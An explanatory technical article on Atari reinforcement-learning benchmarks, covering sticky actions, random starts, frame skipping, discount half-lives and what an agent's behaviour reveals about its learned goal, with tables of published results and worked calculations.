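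Hausknecht and Stone tested memorizing-NEAT and randomized-NEAT on 61 games with three kinds of disturbance, increasing each in steps. They added do-nothing actions at the start, replaced some actions with random ones, or made the emulator repeat the previous action with some probability. Even mild forms of several disturbances made memorizing-NEAT perform significantly worse. Randomized-NEAT scored lower in the undisturbed games but performed better under the disturbances.

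Ranking the agents only on the deterministic games would therefore have favoured the more fragile one. The comparison combines standardised scores from all 61 games, and each point comes from one evaluation, so it is weak evidence about any particular game. It shows that a network with access to the screen may still learn something close to a fixed sequence of actions if nothing in training makes such a sequence fail.

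### Random starts

No-op starts, which begin each episode with a random number of do-nothing actions, date from the 2015 version of DQN. Castro reports that the program draws this number uniformly from 0 to a maximum, which is still 30 in most implementations. Enemies, traffic and timers can therefore be in different states when the agent makes its first choice, so one fixed sequence of actions no longer works in every episode.

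The game is still deterministic once the number of initial do-nothing actions (no-ops) is chosen. With a maximum of 30 no-ops, there are at most 31 different starts, and a program can memorise a good sequence for each. If no game lasts longer than 18,000 frames, a training run of 50 million frames contains at least 2,777 games, or about 90 per start on average. Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute still perform well with no-op starts. The effect of the no-ops also varies by game, and in Freeway they have none.

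Human starts offer more variety. The researcher takes positions from a recording of a person's play and picks one at random for each test game. In 2015, Nair and colleagues used this method to test agents in situations they might never have reached themselves. But the game is still deterministic from the chosen position, so a program given the positions in advance can memorise a continuation for each.

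Human starts also complicate the reported score. An agent can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but only 6 if it starts from a position where its side already has 15. Machado and colleagues therefore note that scores from different starting positions are not comparable, and that it is hard to choose positions that are meaningful and free of the researcher's bias.

Neither method changes the value of an action in a given state, because the Q-learning target does not depend on where an episode began. A random start changes only how often the agent visits each state, and therefore the average return over games. A neural network can benefit from seeing more situations, but the best action in each one stays the same. A trick that depends on perfect timing is worth as much as before once the agent has reached the right position.

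Machado and colleagues give such a trick as an objection to random starts. In Q*bert, an agent can exploit a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Their evidence is a personal communication from another researcher, and they do not describe the bug. It may be the one that Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents later found.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted randomness throughout the game, and they set three requirements for it. The action the emulator carries out should depend only on the agent's choice and the previous action carried out. Agents that don't rely on determinism should score as well as they did without the randomness. The method should not require changes to the emulator.

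Their solution is sticky actions. On each frame, the emulator repeats its previous action with probability ς (a form of the Greek letter sigma) and otherwise carries out the agent's choice. If $a_t$ is the agent's choice on frame $t$ and $A_t$ is the action that the emulator carries out, then

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

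Machado and colleagues use ς = 0.25. If the agent has been moving left and now chooses right, there is a 75% chance that the emulator switches to right on the first frame. Otherwise it keeps moving left and draws again on the next frame. Once it has switched, the previous and chosen actions are the same, so further draws make no difference until the agent chooses something else.

For the old action to continue for exactly k more frames, the emulator has to repeat it k times and then switch. The probability of this is

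$$P(k) = \varsigma^{k}(1-\varsigma)$$

The formula printed in Machado and colleagues' paper has the two factors the wrong way round, as $(1-\varsigma)^k\varsigma$. With ς = 0.25, that version gives only a 25% chance of an immediate switch, while their own definition gives 75%. The correct probabilities are:

| Extra frames of the old action | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.69% |
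| 3 | 1.17% |
| 4 or more | 0.39% |

The mean delay is ς/(1 − ς) = 1/3 of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. When each choice lasts four frames, the emulator skips a choice entirely only if it repeats the old action on all four, which happens with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. If each choice lasted one frame, the probability would be 25%.

Sticky actions mostly delay an action and hardly shorten it. A four-frame action that starts a frame late usually also ends late, because the next action may stick too. A delay can occur only when the agent changes its action, so an agent that holds one direction for a whole second is unaffected during that second, while one that changes direction at every decision may be delayed each time.

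Sticky actions also let the agent revise its choice, because each frame brings a new random draw between the action in progress and the agent's latest choice. A correction can therefore take effect at once, whereas with a random delay the old action runs until the delay is over, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

### Five games with and without sticky actions

To find out which agents relied on determinism, Machado and colleagues trained Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, DQN and the Brute on five games, first with ς = 0 and then with ς = 0.25. The Sarsa(λ) agent estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of many hand-designed features, which record the relative positions of coloured patches on the screen.

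Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and its score was the average over its last 100 training games. An action lasted five frames instead of the now usual four, a game could last at most five minutes, and the agents received no signal when they lost a life. The Brute and Sarsa had 24 runs per setting and DQN had five.

| Game | Brute: off | Brute: on | Sarsa: off | Sarsa: on | DQN: off | DQN: on |
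|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, the two games in which it had been the best of the three. A recorded path with 50 changes of action has only a 0.75⁵⁰ chance, or about one in 1.8 million, of replaying exactly. The version used here can store several possible results for each action, but it treats every new combination of screens as a new history. After a few delayed actions, it reaches a node it has never visited, where it has no stored values and picks actions at random.

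DQN's score changed by 3% or less in four of the games and fell by 11% in Asterix. Each setting had five runs, and the reported spread between runs was large enough that even the drop in Asterix could plausibly be chance.

Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affect only the Brute. That is fair as a comparison of the three agents, but Sarsa also scored lower with sticky actions in all five games. Its score fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, and with 24 runs per setting, those two drops are much too large to be due to chance.

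Sarsa may have relied partly on determinism, or the games may have become harder for any player. The second explanation seems more likely. Sarsa took a random action at 1% of its decisions, or about 36 times in a five-minute game, and DQN did the same after the early part of its training. An agent interrupted that often can't get far by replaying a fixed sequence. Because of these random actions, the learning agents never trained in a perfectly repeatable game, even with sticky actions off. If the games did become harder, sticky actions do not fully meet Machado and colleagues' second requirement.

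Castro and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Dopamine library, using DQN and its successor Rainbow. Sticky actions typically lowered both agents' scores, although Rainbow seemed to improve in Space Invaders. Rainbow still beat DQN with sticky actions on. Castro and colleagues made sticky actions the library's default.

They also found that the ranking changed in Seaquest, where C51 was far ahead of the other agents with the settings from the original papers, but IQN led with Dopamine's settings. This change cannot be attributed to sticky actions alone, because the original settings also end episodes at a lost life and differ from Dopamine's in how the agents explore and when they start learning.

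### Random actions, random frame skips and real delays

Another simple way to make a game unpredictable is to occasionally replace the agent's choice with a random action. Many agents explore this way during training, so they are used to it. But a random action can be one that no sensible player would choose at that moment. With sticky actions, the emulator carries out only actions that the agent has chosen, although it may carry them out late.

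Random frame skips vary how long each action lasts, but don't change which action the agent chose. OpenAI's Gym library introduced this method in 2016. Each new action starts immediately, so the agent has perfect reaction time, but it can't respond to anything that happens before the action ends.

The method also makes discounting random. Suppose an action lasts between two and four frames, the discount factor is γ = 0.99 per decision, and a reward is 60 frames away. The reward is 15 decisions away and has a weight of 0.86 if every action lasts four frames, but it is 30 decisions away and has a weight of 0.74 if every action lasts two. The same reward after the same delay therefore has a different weight in the training objective from one episode to the next. Sticky actions avoid this because the number of frames per decision is fixed.

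Some environments, such as Minecraft, StarCraft and robotics, are unpredictable without added randomness because messages between the agent and the environment can take varying amounts of time. Machado and colleagues point out that this also discourages memorising, but it makes the results depend on the hardware, and with fast enough communication the environment becomes deterministic again.

### Exact timing loses value

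Sticky actions do not change how a game is scored, but they change the probability that a plan succeeds, and therefore the expected score that the agent maximises.

Suppose the previous action was b, the agent now chooses a, and each choice lasts four frames. Let $Q_k$ be the value of playing on if b runs for the first k of those frames and a for the rest. Without sticky actions, choosing a is worth $Q_0$. With ς = 0.25, it is worth

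$$0.75\,Q_0 + 0.1875\,Q_1 + 0.0469\,Q_2 + 0.0117\,Q_3 + 0.0039\,Q_4$$

If a short delay makes no difference, these five values are the same and sticky actions change nothing. If the action has to begin on exactly the right frame, $Q_0$ may be much higher than the others, and sticky actions put a quarter of the weight on those lower values.

A plan with several such moves fails if any one of them fails. The next table gives the chance that they all work, depending on how many frames of delay each can tolerate.

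| Delay that each move can tolerate | 1 move | 5 moves | 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 frame | 93.8% | 72.4% | 27.5% |
| 2 frames | 98.4% | 92.4% | 73.0% |
| 3 frames | 99.6% | 98.1% | 92.5% |

In an invented game, a shortcut brings 100 points but takes five moves with exact timing, and a detour brings 60 points with five moves that can each start up to three frames late. A failed attempt at either earns nothing. Without sticky actions, the agent should take the shortcut. With them, the shortcut is worth 23.7 points on average and the detour 58.8, so the agent should take the detour. (This ignores discounting.)

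Bugs that need a perfectly timed sequence lose value in the same way. The Road Runner exploit, in which the agent has to die at a precise moment, might also lose value, depending on how precise the timing has to be.

Leaving a margin for error helps an agent at the edge of the pyramid in Q*bert. Suppose the agent hops onto a cube at the edge while holding the joystick in the direction of the hop. If the emulator is still carrying out that command when the agent lands, the agent hops again, falls off the pyramid and loses a life. It can prevent this by switching to "do nothing" while still in the air.

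In a deterministic game, the agent can safely switch at any time before landing. With sticky actions, the old command is still active after d frames with probability $\varsigma^d$, so the agent falls off 25% of the time if it switches with one frame left, 6.25% with two and 0.4% with four. It can therefore avoid most of the risk by switching one decision earlier.

This precaution works less well with other kinds of randomness. With a random delay, the old command may continue after the landing even if the agent switched early. With random action noise, a player who stands at the edge and chooses to do nothing can still be made to jump off. Machado and colleagues use Q*bert as their example of both problems.

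The benefit of leaving a margin also depends on how much return the agent loses by dying. In the earlier three-lives game with γ = 0.99, dying at the start reduced the return by 99.3r under life-loss termination and by 0.004r under game-over termination. Switching four frames before landing instead of one lowers the risk of dying by about 24.6 percentage points, which raises the expected return by 24.4r in the first case and 0.001r in the second.

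An agent that trains with both sticky actions and game-over termination, as Machado and colleagues recommend, may therefore have little reason to stay away from an edge while it has spare lives. If each death causes a two-second pause, as in the earlier example, this precaution is worth about 6.4r.

In all of these cases the agent still maximises average return and is not averse to risk. It will accept a 25% chance of falling if the reward for a late switch is large enough. An observer who sees it keep its distance from the edge could easily mistake this for a general preference for safety, but the agent would stop leaving a margin if doing so lowered its average return.

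### Memorise first, then add randomness

Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore*, relies on determinism in its first phase and removes it in its second. In the first phase, it saves the emulator's state whenever it reaches somewhere new. It later restores a saved state, explores from there with up to 100 random actions, most of which repeat the previous one, and keeps the best action sequence that leads to each place. The result is a memorised sequence of actions, much like the Brute's best path.

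In the second phase, a neural network trains with sticky actions on, using ten of these recorded games as demonstrations. It has to learn to reach the same places even when its commands take effect late. The researchers then tested the network with sticky actions as well. These are six of their eleven games:

| Game | Best recorded sequence | Network with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
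| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 |

The networks scored higher than the recordings in seven of the eleven games, lower in three and the same in Freeway. This doesn't show that sticky actions are harmless, because the networks had at least 10 billion frames of further training and the two columns measure different things. The first gives the highest score that a search found, averaged over 50 searches, and the second gives an average over 1,000 test games for each of five trained networks. The scores may have fallen in Gravitar and Venture because the recorded games relied on exact timing, or only because an average is lower than a best score.

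The results show that good play in these games rarely depends on a perfectly repeatable emulator. The researchers had worried that some recordings would contain lucky sequences that no policy could reproduce reliably, but they report that this was not a major obstacle.

Another version never restores a saved state. It learns a policy for returning to earlier places, so it can explore with sticky actions on from the beginning. Given the player's room and position as extra information, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The version that explored in the deterministic emulator first, with similar information, averaged 1,731,645. The two versions differ in more than the randomness, but the gap suggests that a repeatable emulator greatly helps the search for good play, even if the final agent doesn't need it.

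*First return, then explore* describes testing with only no-op starts as deprecated, and its list of the best earlier scores excludes agents tested only that way. The exclusion matters most in Pitfall, where some earlier agents had scored points without sticky actions, but the best earlier average with sticky actions was 0.

Since then, some researchers have used sticky actions and others have not. Castro wrote in 2025 that sticky actions can prevent trivial memorised solutions, especially when combined with no-op starts, and can also affect a game's difficulty. The 2026 work on agents with different playing styles uses sticky actions. AtariBench turns them off, but memorising is less of a concern there because the models do not train on the games.

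### Other kinds of randomness in recent tests

An agent that copes with sticky actions may still fail when the game is unpredictable in another way. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) tested this in *STORI* by modifying four Atari games. They trained two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, which both learn a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next). Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, with three runs per setting.

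In one setting, the program replaced 30% of the agent's choices with random actions:

| Game | DreamerV3: normal | DreamerV3: random actions | STORM: normal | STORM: random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 60.7 | 8.7 | 24.2 | 9.2 |
| Boxing | 84.2 | 39.3 | 86.2 | 29.5 |
| Gopher | 3,235 | 1,137 | 3,812 | 1,304 |
| Bank Heist | 562 | 198 | 1,016 | 128 |

Barsainyan and colleagues call their formula for this setting "sticky actions", but it draws the replacement action at random from all actions, so it describes random action noise. The large losses therefore don't contradict the small ones that Machado and colleagues found for DQN. Barsainyan and colleagues explain that the loss is large in Breakout because one wrong move can lose the ball, while in Boxing the player can step back and recover. In Bank Heist, they had to limit which random actions could occur, because the agent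 would otherwise have kept blowing itself up with its own bombs.

They also added random events that don't depend on the agent's actions. In Gopher, the player fills in holes that a gopher digs. In the modified game, filling in a hole sometimes failed and earned no points. DreamerV3 averaged 11,334 points, more than three times its normal score, but its scores varied enormously between runs. Barsainyan and colleagues suspect that the agent had found a loophole in how the program cancelled rewards. Machado and colleagues avoid this risk by leaving the game itself unchanged, because delaying a joystick command can't create points that the original game would not have awarded.

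In Bank Heist, the random event moved the player to another city with a probability of 0.001. Barsainyan and colleagues repeated one action for 1,000 steps and compared the variance in the game with the variance the world models predicted. Adding the random event raised the measured variance by about 300, but raised the predicted variance by less than 0.02 for both agents. An agent that learns from such predictions may give too little weight to unlikely accidents, and so leave smaller safety margins than its training objective justifies. The test covers only one action in one game, so more tests are needed before drawing a general conclusion.

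A last variant hid the city blocks in Bank Heist in 75% of frames. STORM moved around inside the cities and averaged 43 points. DreamerV3 stayed near the gates, robbed the banks close to them and moved on to the next city. It averaged 850 points, although its three runs differed widely. DreamerV3 had found a way of playing in which the missing information hardly mattered and, as Barsainyan and colleagues point out, had not learned to cope with its absence.

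## Frame skipping and the time scale of an agent's choices

With the usual frame skip of 4, the emulator repeats each chosen action for four frames, so the agent makes 15 choices per second of play instead of 60. According to *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan et al., 2021), DQN's designers repeated actions mainly to save computation. But frame skipping also changes what the agent maximises, because the discount factor applies once per decision and a longer skip puts more game time between decisions.

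Researchers have used many other frame-skip values. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), for example, uses 30 for most Atari games, so the agent chooses an action twice per second.

### One decision step

The wrapper adds up the score changes from all the frames of a decision step, merges the last two screens and, in most setups, clips the summed reward. The agent can't react to anything that happens during a step until the step is over. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) reports that the enemy shots in Space Invaders appear only on every second frame. Merging the screens keeps the agent from missing such objects.

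If the game ends partway through a step, the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper stops repeating the action and returns the reward collected so far, along with the end signal. But it checks the life counter only after the last frame, so when losing a life ends the episode, points scored later in the same step still count towards the action that lost the life. This hardly matters when an action lasts four frames, though a three-second action could include a good part of the next life.

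Because the code clips the sum, a longer skip can merge more scoring events into one. Suppose an agent hits a target every 10 frames for four seconds, which makes 24 hits. With a skip of 4, each hit falls into a different decision step, and the clipped rewards add up to 24. With a skip of 16, the four seconds contain 15 decision steps, so the total is 15, and with a skip of 60 it is 4. If the agent wins 10 points and loses 5 within one step, the clipped reward is 1, the same as if it had lost nothing.

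### The discount factor in seconds

A reward's half-life is the delay after which it counts half as much in the training objective. With a frame skip of k, the half-life in seconds is

$$\frac{k}{60} \times \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma}$$

For γ = 0.99, the second factor is about 69 decision steps.

| Frame skip | Half-life at γ = 0.99 | Weight of a reward 8 seconds away | γ that gives a half-life of 4.6 seconds |
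|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 seconds | 0.008 | 0.9975 |
| 4 | 4.6 seconds | 0.299 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 18.4 seconds | 0.740 | 0.961 |

Suppose an agent can take 10 points immediately or give them up for 25 points eight seconds later, and the training code doesn't clip rewards. Waiting gives the higher game score at every frame skip. But with γ = 0.99, the discounted value of the 25 points is 0.2 at a skip of 1, 7.5 at a skip of 4 and 18.5 at a skip of 16, so the agent should take the 10 points at the two shorter skips and wait at the longest one.

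To keep the time scale constant, a researcher has to change γ along with the skip. If γ₄ is the discount factor at a skip of 4, the matching value at a skip of k is

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_4^{\,k/4}$$

At a skip of 16 and γ = 0.961, the later reward is worth 7.5 again, and the agent goes back to taking the 10 points. The match is approximate because the wrapper adds up the rewards within a step without discounting them. The formula also works in the other direction. An agent with a skip of 4 and γ = 0.9975 has a half-life of 18.4 seconds and can still react 15 times a second.

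Some developers quote the discount in game time. OpenAI reports that while training OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, it raised γ from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds, to 0.9997, a half-life of five minutes. For comparison, it lists the longest half-life in the Rainbow paper as 4.4 seconds, close to the 4.6 seconds in the table.

A longer frame skip also gives an agent much more reason to protect its spare lives, even if the ending rule and discount factor stay the same. In the earlier three-lives game, each life lasts 500 decision steps at a skip of 4. At a skip of 16, it lasts 125 steps, and each step brings four times the reward. Let r still be the reward per four frames, with γ = 0.99. Under game-over termination, dying at the start of the first life now lowers the discounted return by about 23r, compared with 0.004r at a skip of 4. Under life-loss termination,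 the reduction grows from 99r to 286r. The loss in game score is 500r in every case.

### The price of inertia

Repeating an action has a cost when the agent should have changed it. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues measure this with what they call the price of inertia:

$$\Delta = \max_{s,a}\,\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^2)\big)$$

Q*(s, a) is the best return the agent can get after taking action a once in state s, and Q*(s, a²) is the best after taking a twice in a row. The price of inertia is the most that one unwanted repeat can reduce the return anywhere in the task. In the earlier Q*bert example, one extra frame can lose a life, so the price of inertia is at least the value of that life, which depends on the ending rule.

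They then derive a limit on the total loss for a perfect player. Suppose each choice lasts d frames and γ is the discount factor per frame. Each choice adds up to d − 1 unwanted repeats, which together cost at most Δ(1 + γ + … + γ^(d−2)). The agent can suffer this loss once every d frames. Adding up all these losses gives

$$\text{loss} \le \Delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d-1}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{d})}$$

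With γ = 0.9975 per frame, the limit on the loss is 299Δ at a skip of 4 and 374Δ at a skip of 16, and it stays below 399Δ however long the skip. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues construct a task in which the loss reaches this limit, but they expect the loss to be much smaller in practice.

The benefit comes from making fewer decisions. A learning agent acts on estimates that contain errors. If no estimate is off by more than ε, acting on them costs at most

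$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma^{d}}$$

With the same γ, this is 795ε at a skip of 1, 198ε at a skip of 4 and 49ε at a skip of 16. A moderate skip is therefore likely to work best when unwanted repeats do little harm and the agent's estimates are poor.

They tested this in a grid world with pits, where they could control how much return an agent lost by repeating an action by changing the penalty for falling in. Longer skips always lowered the return of an agent that played optimally. But for a Q-learning agent that had to use one estimate for two neighbouring cells, a skip above 1 gave the best results after 6,000 episodes.

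This analysis does not carry over directly to Atari, because the discounting usually differs. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues discount by γ^d per decision. A reward at a given delay therefore keeps the same weight whatever the skip, so frame skipping, unlike a lower discount factor, leaves their definition of long-term reward unchanged. Atari code usually keeps γ = 0.99 per decision at every skip, so the limit on the loss from errors stays at 198ε, and a longer skip makes the agent look further ahead in seconds.

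### Scores at different frame skips

In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (2015), Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues trained agents on six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180. They count only the extra frames, so a skip of 0 means a choice at every frame, and their numbers are one lower than those used elsewhere. They used ESP, a method that evolves the neurons of a small network, and gave the network the positions of objects on the screen. Each setting had five runs of 200 generations, with 100 episodes per generation.

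The table gives the best of the four skips for each game, next to earlier results for HyperNEAT at a skip of 0 and for DQN at 2 or 3.

| Game | Best skip for ESP | ESP | HyperNEAT | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 1,737 | 4,092 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34.2 | 43.6 | 168 |
| Pong | 0 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 3,380 | 2,165 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 | 2,508 | 1,705 |
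| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 | 1,481 | 581 |

Later papers tend to cite the Seaquest result, in which the best agents chose an action only once every three seconds. In Breakout, agents with the same skip always scored 0, because the paddle has to be in the right place when the ball arrives.

A skip of 180 was the best setting for ESP in Seaquest, but HyperNEAT scored higher while choosing an action at every frame. Braylan and colleagues also measured scores in a way that favours lucky games. They scored each run by the highest total any agent had reached in a single episode so far, which by the end was the best of 20,000 episodes. The emulator was deterministic, and a good sequence of actions is easier to find by chance when it contains only one choice every three seconds. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these agents played on average.

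Two groups tried longer skips with deep Q-learning in 2016. Sygnowski and Michalewski trained networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network*, by Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran, used DQN with the screen as input. All scores are from the best test period during training.

| Game and network | Skip 4 | Skip 8 | Skip 20 | Skip 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
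| Breakout, small memory network | 99.6 | 82.9 | – | – |
| Breakout, large memory network | 178.0 | 102.6 | – | – |
| Seaquest, small memory network | 1,360 | 2,064 | – | 2,093 |
| Seaquest, large memory network | 2,680 | 2,284 | – | 2,044 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 5,450 | – | 1,707 | – |

In Breakout, the shorter skip was better for both memory networks. In Seaquest, longer skips helped the small network but hurt the large one and DQN. This may be because a simple network gains more from having fewer decisions to learn, as the analysis of estimation errors would predict. But the differences could also be noise. Scores varied a lot between test periods, and when Sygnowski and Michalewski retested their best Breakout networks, they consistently scored about 30% lower.

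Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also let an agent choose between holding an action for 4 frames and for 20. It scored 10,458 in Seaquest, nearly twice as much as DQN with a fixed skip of 4. The option also raised scores from 1,189 to 2,796 in Space Invaders and from 2,085 to 3,114 in Alien. In Seaquest, the agent held the action for 20 frames in 70% of its choices, so long actions took up about 92% of play.

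They take this as evidence that the agent uses long actions well and keeps short ones for moments that need quick reflexes. But their learning rule also favors long actions, because it applies the same discount factor to each action regardless of its length. With γ = 0.99, a reward eight seconds away has a weight of 0.30 if the agent reaches it in 4-frame steps and 0.79 if it uses 20-frame steps. The agent can therefore raise its discounted return by choosing long actions even when they bring no extra points. The higher game scores are evidence that having long actions available helped, but the 70% share is not a reliable measure of when long actions are useful.

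Researchers still study how long an action should last. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) uses a fighting game to compare fixed skips of 4, 8, 16 and 60 frames with random durations and with durations the agent chooses. Its preliminary tests also tried the earlier method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, which treats each combination of action and duration as a single choice. This did no better than choosing the action and the duration separately.

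### Reflexes, exploration and planning

A longer skip can change a score because the agent reacts more slowly, explores differently or plans over a longer time. Most Atari comparisons change all three at once.

The easiest effect of frame skipping to see is on reaction speed. At a skip of 4, the agent can change its action every 67 milliseconds, and at a skip of 16, every 267 milliseconds. The slower reactions explain why agents with long skips do badly in Breakout and Pong. Braylan and colleagues see slower reactions as an advantage in some games, because they rule out strategies that depend on superhuman reflexes. Earlier researchers had found such strategies in Bowling, Kung Fu Master, Video Pinball and Beam Rider.

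Frame skipping improves exploration because random actions carry the agent further when each one lasts longer. Suppose an untrained agent moves one pixel left or right per frame and picks the direction at random at each decision. With a skip of k, its typical distance from the start after N frames is √(kN) pixels. After 64 frames, that is 8 pixels at a skip of 1, 16 at a skip of 4 and 32 at a skip of 16.

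Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues observed this effect in a soccer simulation in which an agent learned to defend. Choosing actions at random prevented a goal in 10% of episodes when each action lasted one time step, and in 15% when each action lasted 128. After training, an agent with a skip of 32 outperformed a defender from Helios, the team that won the RoboCup competition in 2010 and 2012. An agent trained without repeating actions was only modestly better than random. The task had no discounting, so a longer half-life cannot explain the gain, but having fewer decisions to learn may have contributed.

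An agent can also explore with long actions and still react quickly once trained. *Go-Explore* (2019), an early paper on the method from *First return, then explore*, uses a frame skip of 4 but repeats the previous random action with 95% probability while exploring. The average random action therefore lasts about 20 decision steps, or 1.3 seconds.

Researchers have to vary the discount factor (γ) and the skip separately to isolate planning. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues did this on Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum above a certain height as fast as possible. Without action repeats, lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 cut the average by 11.8 time steps to 95.6. Keeping γ at 1 and repeating each action five times worked even better, and the best combination was a skip of 3 with γ = 0.999. Action repeats therefore helped in this task in a way that changing the discount factor could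 not. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) also varied the two settings separately. Performance depended heavily on the discount factor, while skipping every other frame helped in two of five environments.

A longer half-life probably doesn't explain the Seaquest result at a skip of 180 either, because evolution selects agents by their episode scores and needs no discount factor. The DQN results are harder to interpret. Raising the skip from 4 to 20 slowed reactions and lengthened random actions, and unless the researchers adjusted γ, it also raised the half-life from 4.6 to 23 seconds.

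Comparisons between frame skips also depend on whether training is measured in decisions or frames. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured it in decisions, so their agent with a skip of 20 saw five times as many frames as the one with a skip of 4, but it still scored lower. In *Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions*, Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2021) fixed training at 400,000 frames, so an agent that repeated each action eight times made only 50,000 choices. Using a method that also learns from the skipped frames, they found that repeats of 4 and 8 still helped in Breakout and Freeway. They suggest this is because holding an action for longer improves exploration and increases the difference in value between good and bad choices, which makes the choices easier to rank.

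### Stacked screens and stacked wrappers

The frame skip also determines how far back the agent sees. A single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so most agents receive a stack of four recent screens. At a skip of 4, these span 14 frames, or about a quarter of a second. At a skip of 16, they span 50 frames, or 0.8 seconds. danieltakeshi (2016) wrote the walk-through *Frame Skipping and Preprocessing for Deep Q Networks on Atari 2600 Games* because he found both DQN papers' explanations of skipping and stacking ambiguous.

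Castro varied the frame skip and the number of stacked screens for DQN on five games, with five runs per setting, and found that both can greatly affect performance. He concludes that a single screen shows only part of the game's state. The effect of stacking supports this, since extra screens would add no information if one screen showed the full state. The effect of the frame skip is weaker evidence, because even if one screen showed the full state, a longer skip would slow the agent's reactions and, with a fixed γ, change its objective.

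In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) propose a reward bonus for PPO agents that favours the actions from each agent's best episodes. They disclose that their agents chose an action only once every 16 frames, because both ALE and a wrapper repeated each action four times.

Pham and colleagues report a median score of 148.4% over 49 games, compared with 82.0% for previously published PPO scores. On this scale, 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. They stress that their agent made 10 million decisions, while the PPO agents made 50 million. The gap is much smaller in emulator frames, at 160 million against 200 million. *Go-Explore* warns about confusing these two counts and recommends counting the frames the emulator produces.

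The two groups of agents also trained on different tasks. If both used γ = 0.99, the discount half-life was 18.4 seconds for the new agent and 4.6 seconds for the older ones. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their agent had coarser control, and that they cannot attribute the gain to the bonus because the networks, action repeats and code also differed.

The doubled skip may also have affected what the agent saw. If the outer wrapper merges the last two screens it receives, as the Stable-Baselines3 wrapper does, it merges the 12th and 16th frames of the decision. Both are even-numbered, so the agent would not see an object drawn only on odd frames, which is the problem merging was meant to solve.

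In their controlled comparison, every agent used the same network and 16 frames per choice, which avoids these differences. On ten games, the bonus raised the median score by an average of 4 percentage points over three training runs, but the change in single runs ranged from −43 to +51.

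## What behaviour shows about an agent's learned goal

An agent that steers clear of every enemy looks as if it wants to stay alive. If researchers can produce such an agent by changing when an episode ends, it is tempting to say that they have changed its goal. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The convention changes the training objective.
2. Training moves the policy towards that objective.
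3. The policy's choices reveal the agent's goal.

### Where the argument can fail

Calculating action values shows whether a convention changes the training objective. Ending the episode when a life is lost removes γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state, from the value of an action that loses a life. Sticky actions lower the value of exact timing, but no-op starts leave the value of every action unchanged. A changed objective can still have the same best policy. In Breakout, for example, a good player returns the ball whether the episode ends with the loss of a life or the end of the game.

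Trained agents often fail to maximise their objective. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agents still died on level 1 when the penalty for dying was larger than anything they could gain from it. An observer who inferred the agents' goal from those deaths would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was too small to outweigh the gain.

Inferring an agent's goal from its choices is the weakest step, because in most game situations different goals lead to the same choice. In Breakout, returning the ball keeps the player alive and also breaks bricks, so an agent pursuing only survival would do it, and so would an agent pursuing only points.

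Scores are even weaker evidence of an agent's goal than its choices are. Roderick and colleagues got higher scores in Seaquest with life-loss termination. This could mean that their agent would give up more points to keep a life, or only that it learned sooner that sharks are dangerous.

### Points, terminal marks and habits

An agent may avoid dying because survival earns it more points, or because the terminal mark makes the learning algorithm treat death as a loss of future reward. Avoidance may also have become a habit, so that a network that has dodged sharks in thousands of situations keeps dodging them in one where it no longer helps.

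The earlier three-lives game, in which every step earns r, can distinguish between these explanations if a two-second pause follows each death. With γ = 0.99 and game-over termination, dying at the start of the first life lowers the discounted return by about 26r, and dying at the start of the last life lowers it by 99.3r. Under life-loss termination, either death lowers it by 99.3r. An agent that avoids death only to earn later points should therefore take more risks with a spare life than with its last one.

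To test this, a researcher could stop the emulator at a saved position, change the number of lives in its memory and let the agent play on. Comparing first and last lives in normal play would be less reliable, because the last life often takes place on a harder level. If the agent is more careful on its last life, that supports the points explanation. If it is equally careful whatever the number of lives, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may never have learned to read the life counter on the screen.

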